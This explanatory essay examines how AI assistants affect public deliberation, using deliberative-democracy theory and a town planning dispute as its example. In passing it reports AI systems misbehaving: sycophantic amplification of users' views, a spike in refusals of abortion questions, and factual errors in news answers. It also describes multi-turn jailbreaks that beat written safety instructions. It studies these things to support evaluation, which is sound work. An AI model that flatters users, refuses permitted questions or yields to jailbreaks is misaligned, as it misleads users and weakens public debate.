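# Evaluating AI assistants by their effects on public deliberation as a whole

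## What is a deliberative system, and where do AI assistants enter it?

An AI assistant is a general-purpose chatbot or writing aid built on a large language model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Developers and researchers mostly test assistants by having a grader score individual replies, usually for helpfulness and harmlessness. But very large numbers of people bring public questions to the same few models, so the replies could change how a whole society argues in ways that no single reply would reveal. To judge whether such a change is for the better, we need an account of good public argument at the scale of a society. Political theorists have been working on one since the 1990s, under the name of the deliberative system.

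The idea of a deliberative system is part of the theory of deliberative democracy. In *Deliberative Democracy*, Bächtiger, Dryzek and colleagues (2018) describe an ideal in which people discuss the political issues they face as equals, with mutual respect, and decide on policy in light of that discussion. Their definition of deliberation itself is deliberately minimal, so that one can speak of bad deliberation without contradiction. It covers any communication in which people weigh preferences, values and interests on matters of common concern. Deliberative democracy is usually contrasted with aggregative democracy, which counts votes. In practice the two go together, and discussion before a vote helps people understand the issue, their own interests and other people's. Early theorists stressed giving reasons, but most now also accept personal testimony, storytelling and rhetoric, partly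 because people with less formal education are often more comfortable with them.

### From single forums to a system

Once theorists had worked out the ideal, researchers looked for places that came close to it. They studied legislatures, courts and "mini-publics", which are panels of ordinary citizens, usually chosen more or less at random, who study an issue and report on it. The political theorists Owen and Smith, in *Deliberation, Democracy and the Systemic Turn*, think this work can reasonably be criticised for often looking at each forum in isolation. A citizens' jury of fifteen or twenty people may deliberate very well while the rest of the country pays no attention.

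Different forums are also good at different things. In *The Forum, The System, and the Polity*, Dryzek (2017) cites a Swiss comparison of a parliamentary debate and an online discussion among citizens, both about the same immigration issue. The legislators justified their positions far more fully, while the citizens showed more respect for positions they did not share. Dryzek compares this to a jury trial, where nobody expects the lawyers to change their minds or the jurors to build a case. Either group would look defective on its own, but the trial works because the court joins them.

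The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas had already outlined such a connected system in *Between Facts and Norms*. His model has two tracks: people form opinions informally, in conversation, associations and the press, and formal representative institutions turn opinion into binding decisions. Much then depends on what carries opinion from one track to the other. Habermas compares informal publics to sensors because they pick up problems that institutions have not yet noticed. Bächtiger and colleagues give feminism, environmentalism and gay rights as examples.

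The term "deliberative system" comes from Jane Mansbridge, an American political scientist, who used it in a 1999 essay on everyday talk. She wanted theorists to look beyond official forums and take ordinary conversation seriously, including conversation about social norms that no parliament will ever vote on. Mansbridge and Flaster later illustrated this with the phrase "male chauvinist". They describe how organised activists in small, close-knit groups produce many new concepts, and how "everyday activists", who may have no contact with formal politics, pick out the ones that help them persuade people in their own lives. The 1999 essay also argued that not every exchange has to be respectful, consistent and open-minded, so long as the system as a whole reflects those qualities.

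Robert Goodin, another political theorist, took this further with his idea of distributed deliberation. He considered a stylised version of representative government made up of the party caucus room, the parliamentary debate, the election campaign and the bargaining after the election. None of these stages meets deliberative standards by itself. Goodin argued that the virtues of deliberation can appear at different stages, provided that each appears somewhere, they come in the right order, and the stages support one another.

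Mansbridge and seven co-authors (James Bohman, Simone Chambers, Thomas Christiano, Archon Fung, John Parkinson, Dennis Thompson and Mark Warren) tried to bring these strands together in "A Systemic Approach to Deliberative Democracy", the opening essay of *Deliberative Systems* (2012). Owen and Smith call it the manifesto of the systemic turn, the move to judging the whole system as well as single forums. The essay defines a system as a set of distinguishable parts that do different work and depend on one another to some degree. The parts divide the labour, so that some do what others would do badly, and a change in one part changes some of the others. The system is deliberative if people deal with political conflict through talk: by arguing, demonstrating, expressing and persuading.

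The system's boundaries are wide enough to include the state's binding decisions, preparation for them, informal talk about them, and talk about common concerns that nobody intends the state to settle. The essay's rule for evaluation is to judge the system "as a whole in addition to the parts", so evaluators cannot excuse every bad part because the whole is healthy, or infer from good parts that the whole is healthy. Critics, including Dryzek, doubt that the essay provides a way to apply this rule.

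### What the system is for

The 2012 essay gives a deliberative system three functions, which Dryzek abbreviates as problem-solving, mutual respect and inclusion.

The essay calls problem-solving the epistemic function of a deliberative system, which is to base opinions and decisions on good information and a real weighing of reasons. For example, a woman wants to close the street outside her child's school to cars, and a delivery driver tells her that the diversion would run past a care home. If she thinks again because of this, the system has served its epistemic function in a small way, whatever she decides.

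The ethical function of a deliberative system is to promote mutual respect. Citizens should treat one another as people who share in governing, rather than as obstacles or tools for someone else's plans. Two colleagues who vote for rival parties show this respect when they argue about immigration over lunch and each could afterwards state the other's case fairly.

The democratic function concerns who gets to speak and whether they speak on equal terms. A tenants' association that always meets at two in the afternoon excludes tenants who work day shifts, however good its discussions are. Adding voices does not always increase inclusion, as in Dryzek's example of an internet troll who drives other people out of a debate.

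### The parts of the system

The functions don't specify where in a society they are carried out. To describe this, Dryzek develops Habermas's two tracks into a system of seven components. Burall's *Room for a View* (2015), a study for the British organisation Involve, explains them in plain words to assess democracy in the United Kingdom. The right-hand column below follows that account.

| Component | What it covers | When it is healthy |
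|---|---|---|
| Private sphere | Political conversation at home, at work or in places of worship | It informs the public and empowered spaces and learns from them |
| Public space | The media, civil society and citizens, arguing in the open | Many views are visible and affect one another |
| Empowered space | Bodies that take legitimate collective decisions, such as a parliament | Many views meet there too |
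| Transmission | The passage of views from public space to empowered space | The full range arrives and has some effect on decisions |
| Accountability | What empowered space owes to public space | People with power have to answer for their decisions |
| Meta-deliberation | Public examination of the system itself | The system has ways to notice its own decline |
| Decisiveness | The system's weight against outside forces | It makes the decisions that affect people's lives, and no outside body imposes them |

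The connections between components matter as much as the components themselves. Burall thought the debate over Scottish independence was, in deliberative terms, good for Scots in many ways. But very little of it reached the rest of the United Kingdom, which he took as a sign that something was wrong with the country's deliberative capacity overall. He also considered open government data. Publishing thousands of data sets ought to help, but they will inform only a few debates if most people never hear of them or cannot understand them. Burall judged the United Kingdom's democratic health to be fragile, with poor representation of alternative views in all seven components and weak links between them. He based this judgment on a broad reading of British institutions, not on measurement.

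### Where assistants come in

The 1999 and 2012 essays were written before AI chatbots were widely used, but by 2026 it was hard to describe public argument without them. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) reports that text from language models regularly reaches billions of people through chatbots and search engines. It also cites a study estimating that use of the models accounts for 2.9 percent of all time spent online. That share covers all uses, including homework and recipes, so it shows how widely the models are used but little about their role in politics.

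Metaxa and Engler collect several polls on how people use AI for politics. In a March 2026 poll, 46 percent of Americans said they used AI to get news at least occasionally, and 39 percent had used it at least rarely to understand politics. In a February poll of US voters, 39 percent said they were very or somewhat likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates or elections. They also report that 13 percent of eligible British voters used chatbots for election information in the week before the 2024 general election.

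"At least rarely" includes people who hardly ever do it, and the February poll measured what people expected to do, not what they did. The British number covers a single week in a different country, so it can't be used as the start of a trend. Still, the American polls make it fairly clear that asking an assistant about politics is now ordinary for a large minority. They may understate how common it is, since assistants also write the answers above search results, and some people who read those may not think of that as using AI.

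An assistant can occupy different places among Dryzek's seven components. It can advise people privately, act as an intermediary in search, ghostwrite posts and public comments, and write summaries for officials. To see where each role falls in a planning dispute, suppose a developer has asked a town council for permission to build 150 flats on the car park beside the weekly market.

A woman who has sold cheese at the market for twenty years asks an assistant whether the plan will ruin her. This conversation takes place in the private sphere, the part of the system Mansbridge wanted theorists to attend to, but with an assistant instead of a neighbour. A neighbour might know less about planning rules, but would have a stake in the outcome and would carry some of her worry into the next conversation. The assistant may also draw on what it has stored about her from earlier chats. Metaxa and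 Engler point out that most of the big products now have such a memory, so another trader who asks the same question may well get a different answer.

Across town, a young man who has been looking for a flat for two years types the name of the site into a search engine and reads the AI-written paragraph at the top. Here the assistant stands between public space and its audience. The local paper has run a long article on the developer's record, the traders have a campaign page, and a housing charity has published figures on rents. How much of this reaches him depends on the paragraph. Editors and search rankings have always selected some of what people see, but a ranked list still shows rival sources separately, while the paragraph combines them into one account.

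The council then publishes the application and invites comments, much as regulators do under the "notice and comment" procedures that Bächtiger and colleagues describe. The stallholder types three angry sentences and asks the assistant to turn them into a letter. The young man does the same in favour of the flats, and posts a shorter version on a neighbourhood forum. His post adds to public space, while the two letters belong to transmission. This looks like a gain for the democratic function, because neither of them would otherwise have written to the council. The stallholder's three sentences, though, were about her mother, who had the stall before her, and about customers who come mainly to talk. If the assistant turns them into four tidy paragraphs on traffic and deliveries, the council receives a more usable document but learns less about why she objects.

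A planning officer has two days to deal with seven hundred comments, so an assistant condenses them into two pages for the committee to read. The assistant is now working at the end of transmission, just before the comments reach empowered space. Four of the comments came from wheelchair users who cross the car park because it is the only step-free way to the health centre. A summary that ranks themes by frequency will put that point near the bottom or leave it out, whereas an officer reading all the comments might have noticed it in the first of the four. Such a summary could be accurate about everything it contains and still fail Burall's test for transmission, which asks for the full range of views.

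The committee approves the flats. Residents who want to know why can ask an assistant to explain the minutes, which gives the assistant a part in accountability too. Whether officers should use AI summaries at all is a question for meta-deliberation, but the town can argue about it only if the council discloses that it used them.

The 2012 definition assumes that the parts of the system differ from one another, so that a newspaper can catch what a council misses and a neighbour can correct the newspaper. The stallholder, the young man and the planning officer sit in different parts of the system and want different things from it, but the replies they received could all have come from the same model.

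## What does grading single answers measure, and what can it not see?

A developer checking the replies in the market dispute would usually take them one at a time. A grader would read the stallholder's question and the assistant's reply, mark the reply, then do the same for the young man's. Nobody would need to know that the two live in the same town, or what the council ended up reading.

### From a preference to a score

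Much of this grading starts with a person picking the better of two replies that the assistant wrote to the same prompt. Most people find this easier than giving marks out of ten, and it avoids the problem that some graders mark more harshly than others. Suppose the stallholder asks whether the flats will ruin her. The grader prefers reply A, which explains how the council will decide and when comments close, to reply B, which agrees that the plan is a disgrace and gives some arguments against it.

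The developer collects many thousands of these choices and fits a second model to them, the reward model, which gives a number r(x, y) to any reply y to a prompt x. To connect the numbers with the choices, developers commonly use a formula that two statisticians, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, published in 1952:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}}$$

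If A and B have the same score, the formula gives A a 50 percent chance of winning. A lead of one point raises that to 73 percent, and a lead of two points to 88 percent. The developer fits the reward model by adjusting it to make the graders' actual choices as probable as possible. The developer can then score new replies without asking graders, and can train the assistant to write replies that score well.

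The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding ten points to every possible reply to the stallholder would change none of the predictions, so the scores can rank those replies but have no zero point that separates good from bad. The formula also turns disagreement among graders into a gap between scores. If 60 percent of them prefer A and 40 percent prefer B, A ends up about 0.4 points ahead, and training for higher scores then pushes the assistant towards A for everybody. If graders tend to prefer common arguments, as some evidence suggests, the reward model will score those arguments higher.

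A comparison records which reply someone preferred, but not why. A rubric, a written list of criteria, makes the reasons explicit and lets the developer use another language model to do the marking. In *Constitutional Adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) used one Claude model to judge whether small open models had given in to "jailbreaks", prompts that try to trick a model into helping with something harmful. A reply counted as harmful only if it was specific and convincing enough to score above 0.5. A second Claude model marked the opposite fault, refusing harmless requests, with 0 for full compliance, 0.5 for a partial refusal and 1 for a full one. The researchers read some of the jailbreak replies themselves to check the marking.

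### What helpful and harmless mean

In 2022, Anthropic released one of the first large sets of human comparisons, for which it had mostly let graders decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. Developers now publish long documents on the subject, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) ties helpfulness to users' autonomy and their ability to adapt the tool to their needs. It sorts the risks into three kinds: the model pursues the wrong goal, makes a mistake such as giving the wrong dose of a medicine, or follows an instruction it should have refused.

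OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the October 2026 version, which reorganised the guidance around five values. According to Newsroom America's summary, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions, and human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The model should also approach questions objectively unless someone explicitly asks it to take a side, and should not choose a side by guessing what the user wants to hear.

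Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, defines helpfulness as attending to what people ask for, the goals behind the request, standards they would not think to mention, and their longer-term wellbeing. When weighing a possible harm, Claude should consider how likely and severe it is, how many people it would affect, and whether the information requested is freely available.

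Both companies' accounts of helpfulness start with the user. Effects on other people count mainly as harms, and only if the grader can foresee them from the reply. Suppose the stallholder is pleased with her polished letter, but it leaves the council slightly less well informed about why she objects. The letter is helpful by these accounts, and hardly any grader would mark it as harmful.

### Two tests of political bias

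The two companies have also published tests aimed at politics, which come closer to the concerns of deliberative theory. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair makes the same kind of request from opposite political sides, such as defending the Democrats' healthcare policy and defending the Republicans'. The tasks range from persuasive essays to funny stories. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the replies mainly on even-handedness, meaning that both replies engage with the request and offer similar depth and evidence. Three careful paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would get a low score. The grader also checked whether replies acknowledged opposing views and whether the model refused to answer.

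| Model (November 2025) | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

The top four are too close to rank. The gap between Claude and GPT-5 is also hard to interpret, because Anthropic gave Claude its usual system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before any conversation), which told it to be even-handed, but gave GPT-5 none. Anthropic found that system prompts can make an appreciable difference.

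A Claude model might be biased when grading Claude's replies. When GPT-5 regraded a sample, the two models agreed on even-handedness 92 percent of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85 percent of the time. This shows that the two models grade consistently, but both could miss the same problems. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes one way they differed. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply sounded helpful and neutral but never did what the user had asked.

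OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses questions on about 100 topics, with five versions for each topic, ranging from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 thinking, a version of GPT-5 that reasons before it replies, scored the replies from 0 to 1, with 1 the most biased, based on five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side selectively, and refusing without good reason. Amplifying the user's view is a form of sycophancy, which could matter a great deal for public debate, so the test covers at least one such fault.

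The older models' worst scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower. Even OpenAI's own reference answers scored above zero. Replies stayed close to objective on neutral or mildly slanted questions but became moderately biased on charged ones, and charged liberal prompts had the larger effect.

OpenAI also ran its grader on a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that less than 0.01 percent of all replies showed signs of political bias. Because that total includes replies about things like recipes and code, the estimate is a poor measure of how often replies on political topics are biased. At that rate, a billion replies could still include up to 100,000 with signs of bias.

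The published results are from late 2025, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. Both tests focused on the United States. Anthropic graded one reply to each short prompt and gave every pair equal weight, regardless of how much people cared about the topic. Its customers can configure Claude differently in their own products, so the planning officer's summarising tool might behave quite unlike the version that scored 94 percent. OpenAI's test left out web search, which is how the young man came across his AI-written paragraph. *LLM Civic Discourse*, a short primer on how language models handle politics, argues that automated monitoring needs to mirror how people use the models, so it calls for large studies of users to guide the choice of prompts.

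Even with better prompts, grading single answers would not detect repetition across them. An assistant could give everyone in favour of the flats the same three excellent arguments, and everyone against them another three that are just as good. The council would then read the same six arguments seven hundred times, but the assistant could still get full marks for even-handedness.

### Why the average misses some things

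The reason is partly mathematical. Nearly all the scores above have the same form:

$$S(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,g(x, y)\,]$$

The evaluator draws prompts x from a collection D, has the assistant π write a reply y to each, grades each reply with a rule g, and averages the grades. The rule g can be as sophisticated as you like.

Suppose there are two sound arguments about the flats, one about their effect on rents and the other about the loss of the step-free path to the health centre, and a short reply has room to develop only one. One assistant always gives the rent argument, another always gives the path argument, and a third gives each argument half the time. The third assistant's average grade must fall exactly halfway between the other two, so no rule for grading single answers can rank it above both. But if a thousand residents consult the third assistant,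 the town will almost certainly hear both arguments, while with either of the others it will hear only one. Real replies can hold more than one argument, but a planning dispute also has more arguments than fit in a reply.

Grading single answers also cannot detect correlation between users. The third assistant might choose an argument separately for each resident, or it might make one choice for the whole town, for example because its search tool found the same article for everyone that week. Each resident has an even chance of getting either argument in both cases, so the average is the same. The town's debate would differ, though, because in the second case every resident gets the same argument.

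Anthropic's paired evaluation goes a step beyond averaging single-answer marks, since the grader reads two replies together to check whether opposing sides got equal treatment. It doesn't check whether a thousand people on the same side all got the same letter. An evaluator could test for this by measuring how similar the replies to one side are. Averaging single-answer marks doesn't measure that similarity.

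The effect of a reply also depends on what the user does with it and what people hear elsewhere. A resident may argue with the assistant's letter, rewrite it, or send it unread. An argument that is new to the town on Monday may add nothing by Friday, once the local paper has printed it. An evaluator could build all this into g by marking each reply for what it adds to the arguments already in circulation, but someone would first have to find out what those arguments are, and g would need revising whenever they changed.

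Assistants also change over time, sometimes without notice. Metaxa and Engler run AI Watchman, a project that puts the same questions to language models every week. In September 2025, while the Texas legislature was debating a bill to restrict abortion medication, they found GPT-5 refusing prompts about abortion more often. A week later the rate was back to normal. They do not claim to know why. The refusals rose just when Texans had most reason to ask, but a test run in August and repeated in October could have missed the change.

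### Five units of evaluation

An evaluator can widen the view in stages.

| Unit | What the evaluator examines | A question from the market dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | One reply to one prompt | Did the assistant give the stallholder the right deadline? |
| Conversation | Everything said to one person | After twenty messages, does it still mention the case for the flats? |
| Answering policy | One way of replying, applied to everyone who might send the same message | How should it treat all requests for an objection letter, including a few from people using false names? |
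| Population of users | What all the users do with the replies, taken together | Do the seven hundred comments still contain different reasons? |
| Institution | What a public body does with what reaches it | Does the committee learn about the step-free path, and respond? |

Both political tests are close to the first row. OpenAI's sample of real traffic includes very many users, but each reply is graded separately, so it also belongs in that row.

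Testing whole conversations instead of single answers can change the result. Lowet and Kurzeja found that written safety instructions protected a small model fairly well against several single-message jailbreaks. When an attacker adapted over several messages, the instructions did much worse than the method under test, which alters the model's internal workings. A developer who had tested only single replies would have overrated the instructions. The study tested small models on harmful requests, not politics, but it gives some reason to doubt that a politically balanced first reply guarantees a balanced conversation.

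Anthropic's constitution deals directly with answering policies. Claude usually can't verify who is writing, so Anthropic asks it to imagine the full range of people who might plausibly send a given message and choose the way of responding that would be best overall. Claude should refuse some requests even if only one sender in a million could use the answer to do serious harm, and it can grant others even if most senders have bad intentions, because the possible harm is small. This improves on judging a reply by its effect on one imagined user, but it still adds up the effects on separate senders. A letter that is good for each of five hundred people might be bad for the council if all five hundred send it, and adding up the separate benefits will not reveal that.

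Elsewhere in the constitution, Anthropic raises concerns about the whole population. It notes that because all copies of a model share the same parameters, their choices are highly correlated and consistent mistakes compound. Anthropic wants Claude to help people reason well by their own lights, to be wary of flattening the world's diversity, and to play a good part in an information environment that AI increasingly shapes. It had already been training earlier Claude models towards related traits, including not producing rhetoric that could unduly alter people's political views or sow division. These concerns are almost exactly what single-answer grading misses, and the even-handedness test does not measure any of them across users.

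OpenAI's published norms have a similar gap. Its 2025 Model Spec ruled out using its models for manipulation at scale or for eroding participation in civic processes, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports that the 2026 version left these red lines unchanged. The red lines are promises about what OpenAI will allow, but participation could also erode without anyone intending it, if residents stopped going to meetings because their assistant had already explained everything.

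The new Spec also limits how far the model itself should think about society. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns that a model that privately decides "what future society should choose" undermines human agency. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* likewise treats benefiting humanity as the company's goal, not one for its models to pursue on their own. This seems right to me for a single conversation. The stallholder asked for a letter, and an assistant that quietly weakened it to balance the town's debate would be deceiving her. But if the model should not look after the population of users, people have to, and they need evidence about that population to do so. Even for single replies, the Spec is partly an aspiration. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports OpenAI's admission that its models do not yet fully reflect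 it.

As for institutions, neither political test follows a reply as far as a public body.

### The case for grading single answers

A developer can still learn a lot from single answers at little expense. Anthropic's test needs a few thousand replies and a model to grade them. The prompts and grading instructions are public, so anyone can repeat the test, although the scores vary a little from run to run. A developer can also run it before release, when it can still change the product in response to a bad result. It is also clear which company is responsible for each result. Meta, for example, was responsible for explaining Llama 4's 66 percent. By contrast, if a town's debate gets worse over a year in which its newspaper closes and half the residents start using three different assistants, it will be very hard to say which company should do what.

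Single-answer grading can measure an assistant's effect on a debate when the assistant contributes only a small part of it. If an assistant writes one in a thousand of the letters a council receives, its letters barely change the overall mix, and their effects on the debate roughly add up. A grader who knew which arguments the council already had could score each letter by what it added, and the average score would be a fair estimate of the assistant's effect. The estimate is no longer fair once the assistant writes half the letters, because the value of each letter then depends on the assistant's other letters.

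Single answers also contain many faults worth finding. Metaxa and Engler cite a 2025 BBC test in which four assistants were given BBC news stories and introduced factual errors into 19 percent of their answers about them. They also cite research showing that models give less accurate information, and refuse more often, when the user has weaker English or less education. An overall average would hide these differences between users, but researchers can find them by averaging the same marks separately for each group. Single-answer grading can therefore partly measure the democratic function, the equal inclusion of voices.

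Some of these faults would not show up in any measure of the whole system. If the assistant gives the stallholder the wrong closing date, she loses her chance to comment, but the council still receives hundreds of letters with much the same range of arguments. Only someone who checks the answer she was given will find the mistake.

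## What criteria does the theory offer, and do they survive its critics?

We can recognize a wrong closing date as a fault without a theory of democracy, but it is much harder to say what would count as a fault in the town's debate as a whole. The theory starts from the three functions in the 2012 essay. We can turn each into a question about an assistant by comparing the debate the town had with the one it would have had without the assistant.

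### From functions to questions

The epistemic question is whether the assistant raises or lowers the number of relevant considerations that reach the people who decide. This follows John Parkinson, who co-wrote the essay and whom Owen and Smith quote as saying that a system is deliberative to the extent that it enlarges the pool of perspectives, claims, narratives and reasons available to decision-makers. In the market dispute, an evaluator would list the points that the planning committee had in front of it, then estimate what would have been on the list if residents had written their own letters and an officer had read them all. Those letters might have added the step-free path to the health centre but left out a legal ground for objecting that no resident knew about.

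The ethical question is whether people who use the assistant come to respect their opponents more or less. According to the 2012 essay, deliberating with someone means seeing them as the author of their own reasons and being open to being moved by what they say. Polite posts are therefore not enough. If the assistant gives the young man three excellent rebuttals but no idea why the stallholder cares about her pitch, he can win the argument without considering her reasons.

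For the democratic function, the evaluator asks who now gets a hearing and who has lost one. Including an internet troll can drive other people out, and excluding people in one place can bring more people in elsewhere. Dryzek cites a historical comparison in which governments shut environmentalists out of policy-making, and in some cases this helped a lively green movement grow, which eventually made policy more inclusive. Suppose three hundred people write to the council only because the assistant helped them, and the council copes by summarising letters instead of reading them. The evaluator has to look at who got through to the committee in the end, because counting letters would show only the gain.

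### Five ways for a system to fail

The 2012 essay also lists five failures, one of which is that the parts of a system become too tightly coupled to correct one another. If one model writes the residents' letters, the paragraph above the search results and the officer's summary, a mistake about the number of parking spaces could appear in all three without anyone noticing.

Parts of a deliberative system can also become decoupled, so that good reasons arising in one never reach the others. For example, residents might work out their views in private chats and take them no further. Democratic Audit's *Coupling the relationships between different democratic institutions and practices* (2016) reports research suggesting that a link between two sites is not enough, and that the people involved also have to do things they find uncomfortable, build new relationships and deal with unfamiliar ideas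 and rules. A two-page summary of residents' views would link the chats to councillors without requiring councillors to do any of this.

A system can fail because its parts are connected too little or too much, so an evaluator can't simply reward more connection. Good reasons should spread between the parts, and errors should reach someone who can stop them.

Two further failures concern power. Institutional domination means that one institution controls the rest, as a ruling party does in a one-party state. To test for this, an evaluator would ask how much the town's debate would shift if one company, or a government pressuring it, changed one model's instructions. Social domination means that one class or interest has undue influence over many parts of the system. To test for that, an evaluator would ask whose concerns and way of talking the letters come to reflect.

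The fifth failure is entrenched partisanship, in which people will not listen to any position that comes from the other side. A sycophantic assistant could make this worse, and one that explained opponents' reasons well could ease it.

### When an assistant translates

Summarising and ghostwriting are forms of translation between parts of the system. Neblo and White (2018), in *Politics in Translation*, suggest that deliberative politics, viewed as a system, may consist of such translations. They propose four conditions for one site to influence another.

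The first criterion is awareness: people at each site have to know what the other sites are doing, directly or through a chain of intermediaries. The second is translatability, which requires them to understand what other sites produce and to produce things that others can understand. The third, receptivity, means engaging with what arrives instead of dismissing it, while still telling relevant material from irrelevant. The fourth is flexibility, the ability to act on what they have learned. A committee may understand the point about the step-free path and take it seriously, but still have no power to change the developer's plans at that stage.

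Assistants bear most directly on translatability. For Neblo and White, a message has to be simple enough to cross from one setting to another but specific enough to keep its meaning. They compare the danger to the game of telephone, in which a whispered sentence changes as it goes round the room even though every player tries to repeat it faithfully. The stallholder's objection is reworded at least twice, when one assistant drafts her letter and when another condenses it. By the end, "my regulars come to talk" could easily have become "concerns about community impact".

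A model can distort people's concepts as well as their wording. Zaghouani (2026), in *Cultural Adaptation in Large Language Models for Political Discourse*, discusses fieldwork among Wolof speakers in Senegal, for whom *demokaraasi* has more to do with collective security and solidarity than with choosing between candidates. A model that learned its politics mainly from English texts may treat the word as equivalent to "democracy" and miss the speaker's point. Zaghouani also worries that models flatten disagreement and amplify dominant ways of framing an issue. One safeguard he proposes is to make every statement in a summary traceable to its source passages, which would let an officer click through to what the four wheelchair users said.

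Assistants also offer a real benefit, because they can supply much of the expertise citizens need to turn the effects of regulation on their lives into demands that institutions can act on. Neblo and White think this is the hardest translation citizens face, and that it takes imagination as well as expertise. But they also think that translation improves with practice, and residents who always leave it to an assistant will get less practice.

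Officials have to translate too, and Dean (2023) notes in *Deliberating Like a State* that democratic theorists have written notoriously little about public administration, although it is the largest part of the democratic state. The theory therefore offers little guidance on the planning officer's summary.

### Owen and Smith's objections

All these questions are about the functions, and Owen and Smith doubt that the functions are the right things to ask about. The ideal behind deliberative democracy, as they understand it, is that laws and policies are legitimate when free and equal citizens have justified them to one another. They argue that systemic theories are moving away from this ideal.

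A system could count as deliberative even if almost no citizens deliberated. In Goodin's distributed deliberation, citizens only vote. Under Parkinson's formula, the decision-makers must deliberate well, but whether the perspectives they consider came from deliberation is "neither here nor there". In a town where each resident talked only to an assistant that wrote their letters, another assistant could summarise the letters so well that the committee considered every relevant point. The town would then do very well on the epistemic question, although no resident had listened to any other.

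Owen and Smith think that the residents would be unable to see themselves as equals reasoning together, only as separate people whose views someone had collected, and that they would miss reasons that emerge only in discussion. If the stallholder and the young man had met, they might have arrived at flats above a covered market, with the path running through it. An assistant could suggest the same scheme to each of them, but it would not be a compromise they had worked out together and could both defend to their own side.

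They also object to counting perspectives at all. The count treats perspectives as if they already existed, but institutions help to create them. A reform that produces more perspectives therefore improves the system by definition, even if it only splits people into smaller and angrier groups. An assistant that gave each market trader a personal grievance would add to the pool of arguments, but it might also stop the traders from forming a common position. The count also leaves out citizens' abilities. Decision-makers depend on people who can form arguments and choose good representatives, and a town could produce more arguments this year while its citizens become less able to produce them in the future.

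The most discussed objection is that the theory lets good effects excuse bad speech. In a 2010 book, Dryzek discussed Pauline Hanson, an Australian populist politician. He granted that she had little commitment to deliberative norms and was "not averse to racial stereotyping". Even so, he thought her activities had, on balance, made the polity more deliberative, at least in one sense, because views that people had taken for granted or pushed to the margins became clearer and others could engage with them in public. He concluded that we cannot infer how rhetoric affects the system from the speaker's intentions.

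Owen and Smith agree about intentions and accept that support for someone like Hanson can be a useful sign that some voters feel excluded. They object to the stronger claim that Hanson's rhetoric itself improved the system. It was regularly racist and often targeted vulnerable groups, so anyone who credits it with opening up debate is trading those people's standing as equal citizens for a benefit to everyone else. They compare this to John Rawls's complaint that utilitarianism, by adding up welfare across people, ignores that they are separate people.

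The same problem affects any average. Suppose an evaluator rates from 0 to 10 how respectfully opponents treat each of 100 residents, and everyone starts at 6. After a year with an assistant, the average has risen to 6.5 because ninety residents are now at 7, but the other ten, all from one minority, have fallen to 2.

### Parts, wholes and public justification

Mansbridge and her co-authors anticipated some of this. They warn in their essay that, without criteria for when bad behaviour helps the system, theorists risk finding that everything contributes to it somehow. Their rule is to judge the parts as well as the whole, so a racist speech still counts as bad whatever its effects. But the rule doesn't determine how much a bad part should count against a good whole, and Owen and Smith find the essay's three functions too weak to settle the matter.

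Dennis Thompson, who also co-wrote the essay, gives a stricter reply. He accepts that not every practice in a democracy has to be deliberative, but holds that "every practice should at some point in time be deliberatively justified". Parliaments can have whips and courts can have partisan lawyers, provided the public has at some point been able to argue about these arrangements and has found good reasons for them. By this rule, an assistant may write one-sided letters if people know it does so and have had a chance to object, but it may not follow a hidden instruction to favour the developer.

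Thompson's rule is attractive because people can check roughly whether it has been met. They can look at what a company or council disclosed and whether anyone with power had to respond to criticism. Its weakness is that societies rarely examine their own ways of arguing. Dryzek associates such deep reflection with constitutional crises, which leaves many ordinary practices unexamined. "At some point in time" could also mean long after a practice has done damage.

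Owen and Smith therefore suggest a "deliberative minimum", a basic level of respect that every part of the system must meet. They allow an exception, taken from the political theorist Archon Fung, for oppressed people whose opponents refuse to reason with them. The worse their political circumstances, the further they may depart from deliberative norms.

They also sketch two alternatives to the systemic theories. One returns the focus to citizens by asking how far the system helps them take a "deliberative stance", which means relating to others as equals and exchanging reasons as if they had to reach a practical judgment together. An evaluator would look at how many people are able and willing to do this and how evenly that ability is spread. Thompson pointed out to them that citizens might reason together well and still have no influence on decisions, so they add that the places where citizens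 deliberate need links to the places where power lies. The other drops the idea of a deliberative system and asks what role deliberation should play in a democratic system, alongside voting, protest and bargaining.

Dryzek doubts that the deliberative stance can serve as a criterion. He asks how anyone would know whether citizens had adopted it, whether it is better for many people to adopt it a little or for a few to adopt it a lot, and how an evaluator gets from individuals to a verdict on a whole society. He proposes that theorists add the polity to the forum and the system as a third image of deliberative democracy. The polity is the wider political community, held together by shared norms about how people should treat one another and what is open to dispute. In his view, forums make sense only within a system, and the system's democratic quality can be judged only by its effect on the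 polity. The test is whether the system helps people shape those shared norms through discussion that is competent, critical, inclusive and egalitarian.

He illustrates the difference with the financial crisis of 2008. Journalists became more critical, the public took an interest in banking, and legislatures occasionally made bankers explain themselves. Judged as a system, public deliberation had improved. But shared economic assumptions hardly changed, so he considers the improvement shallow. He admires the debate before Scotland's 2014 referendum more for its attention to what kind of country Scots wanted than for its volume.

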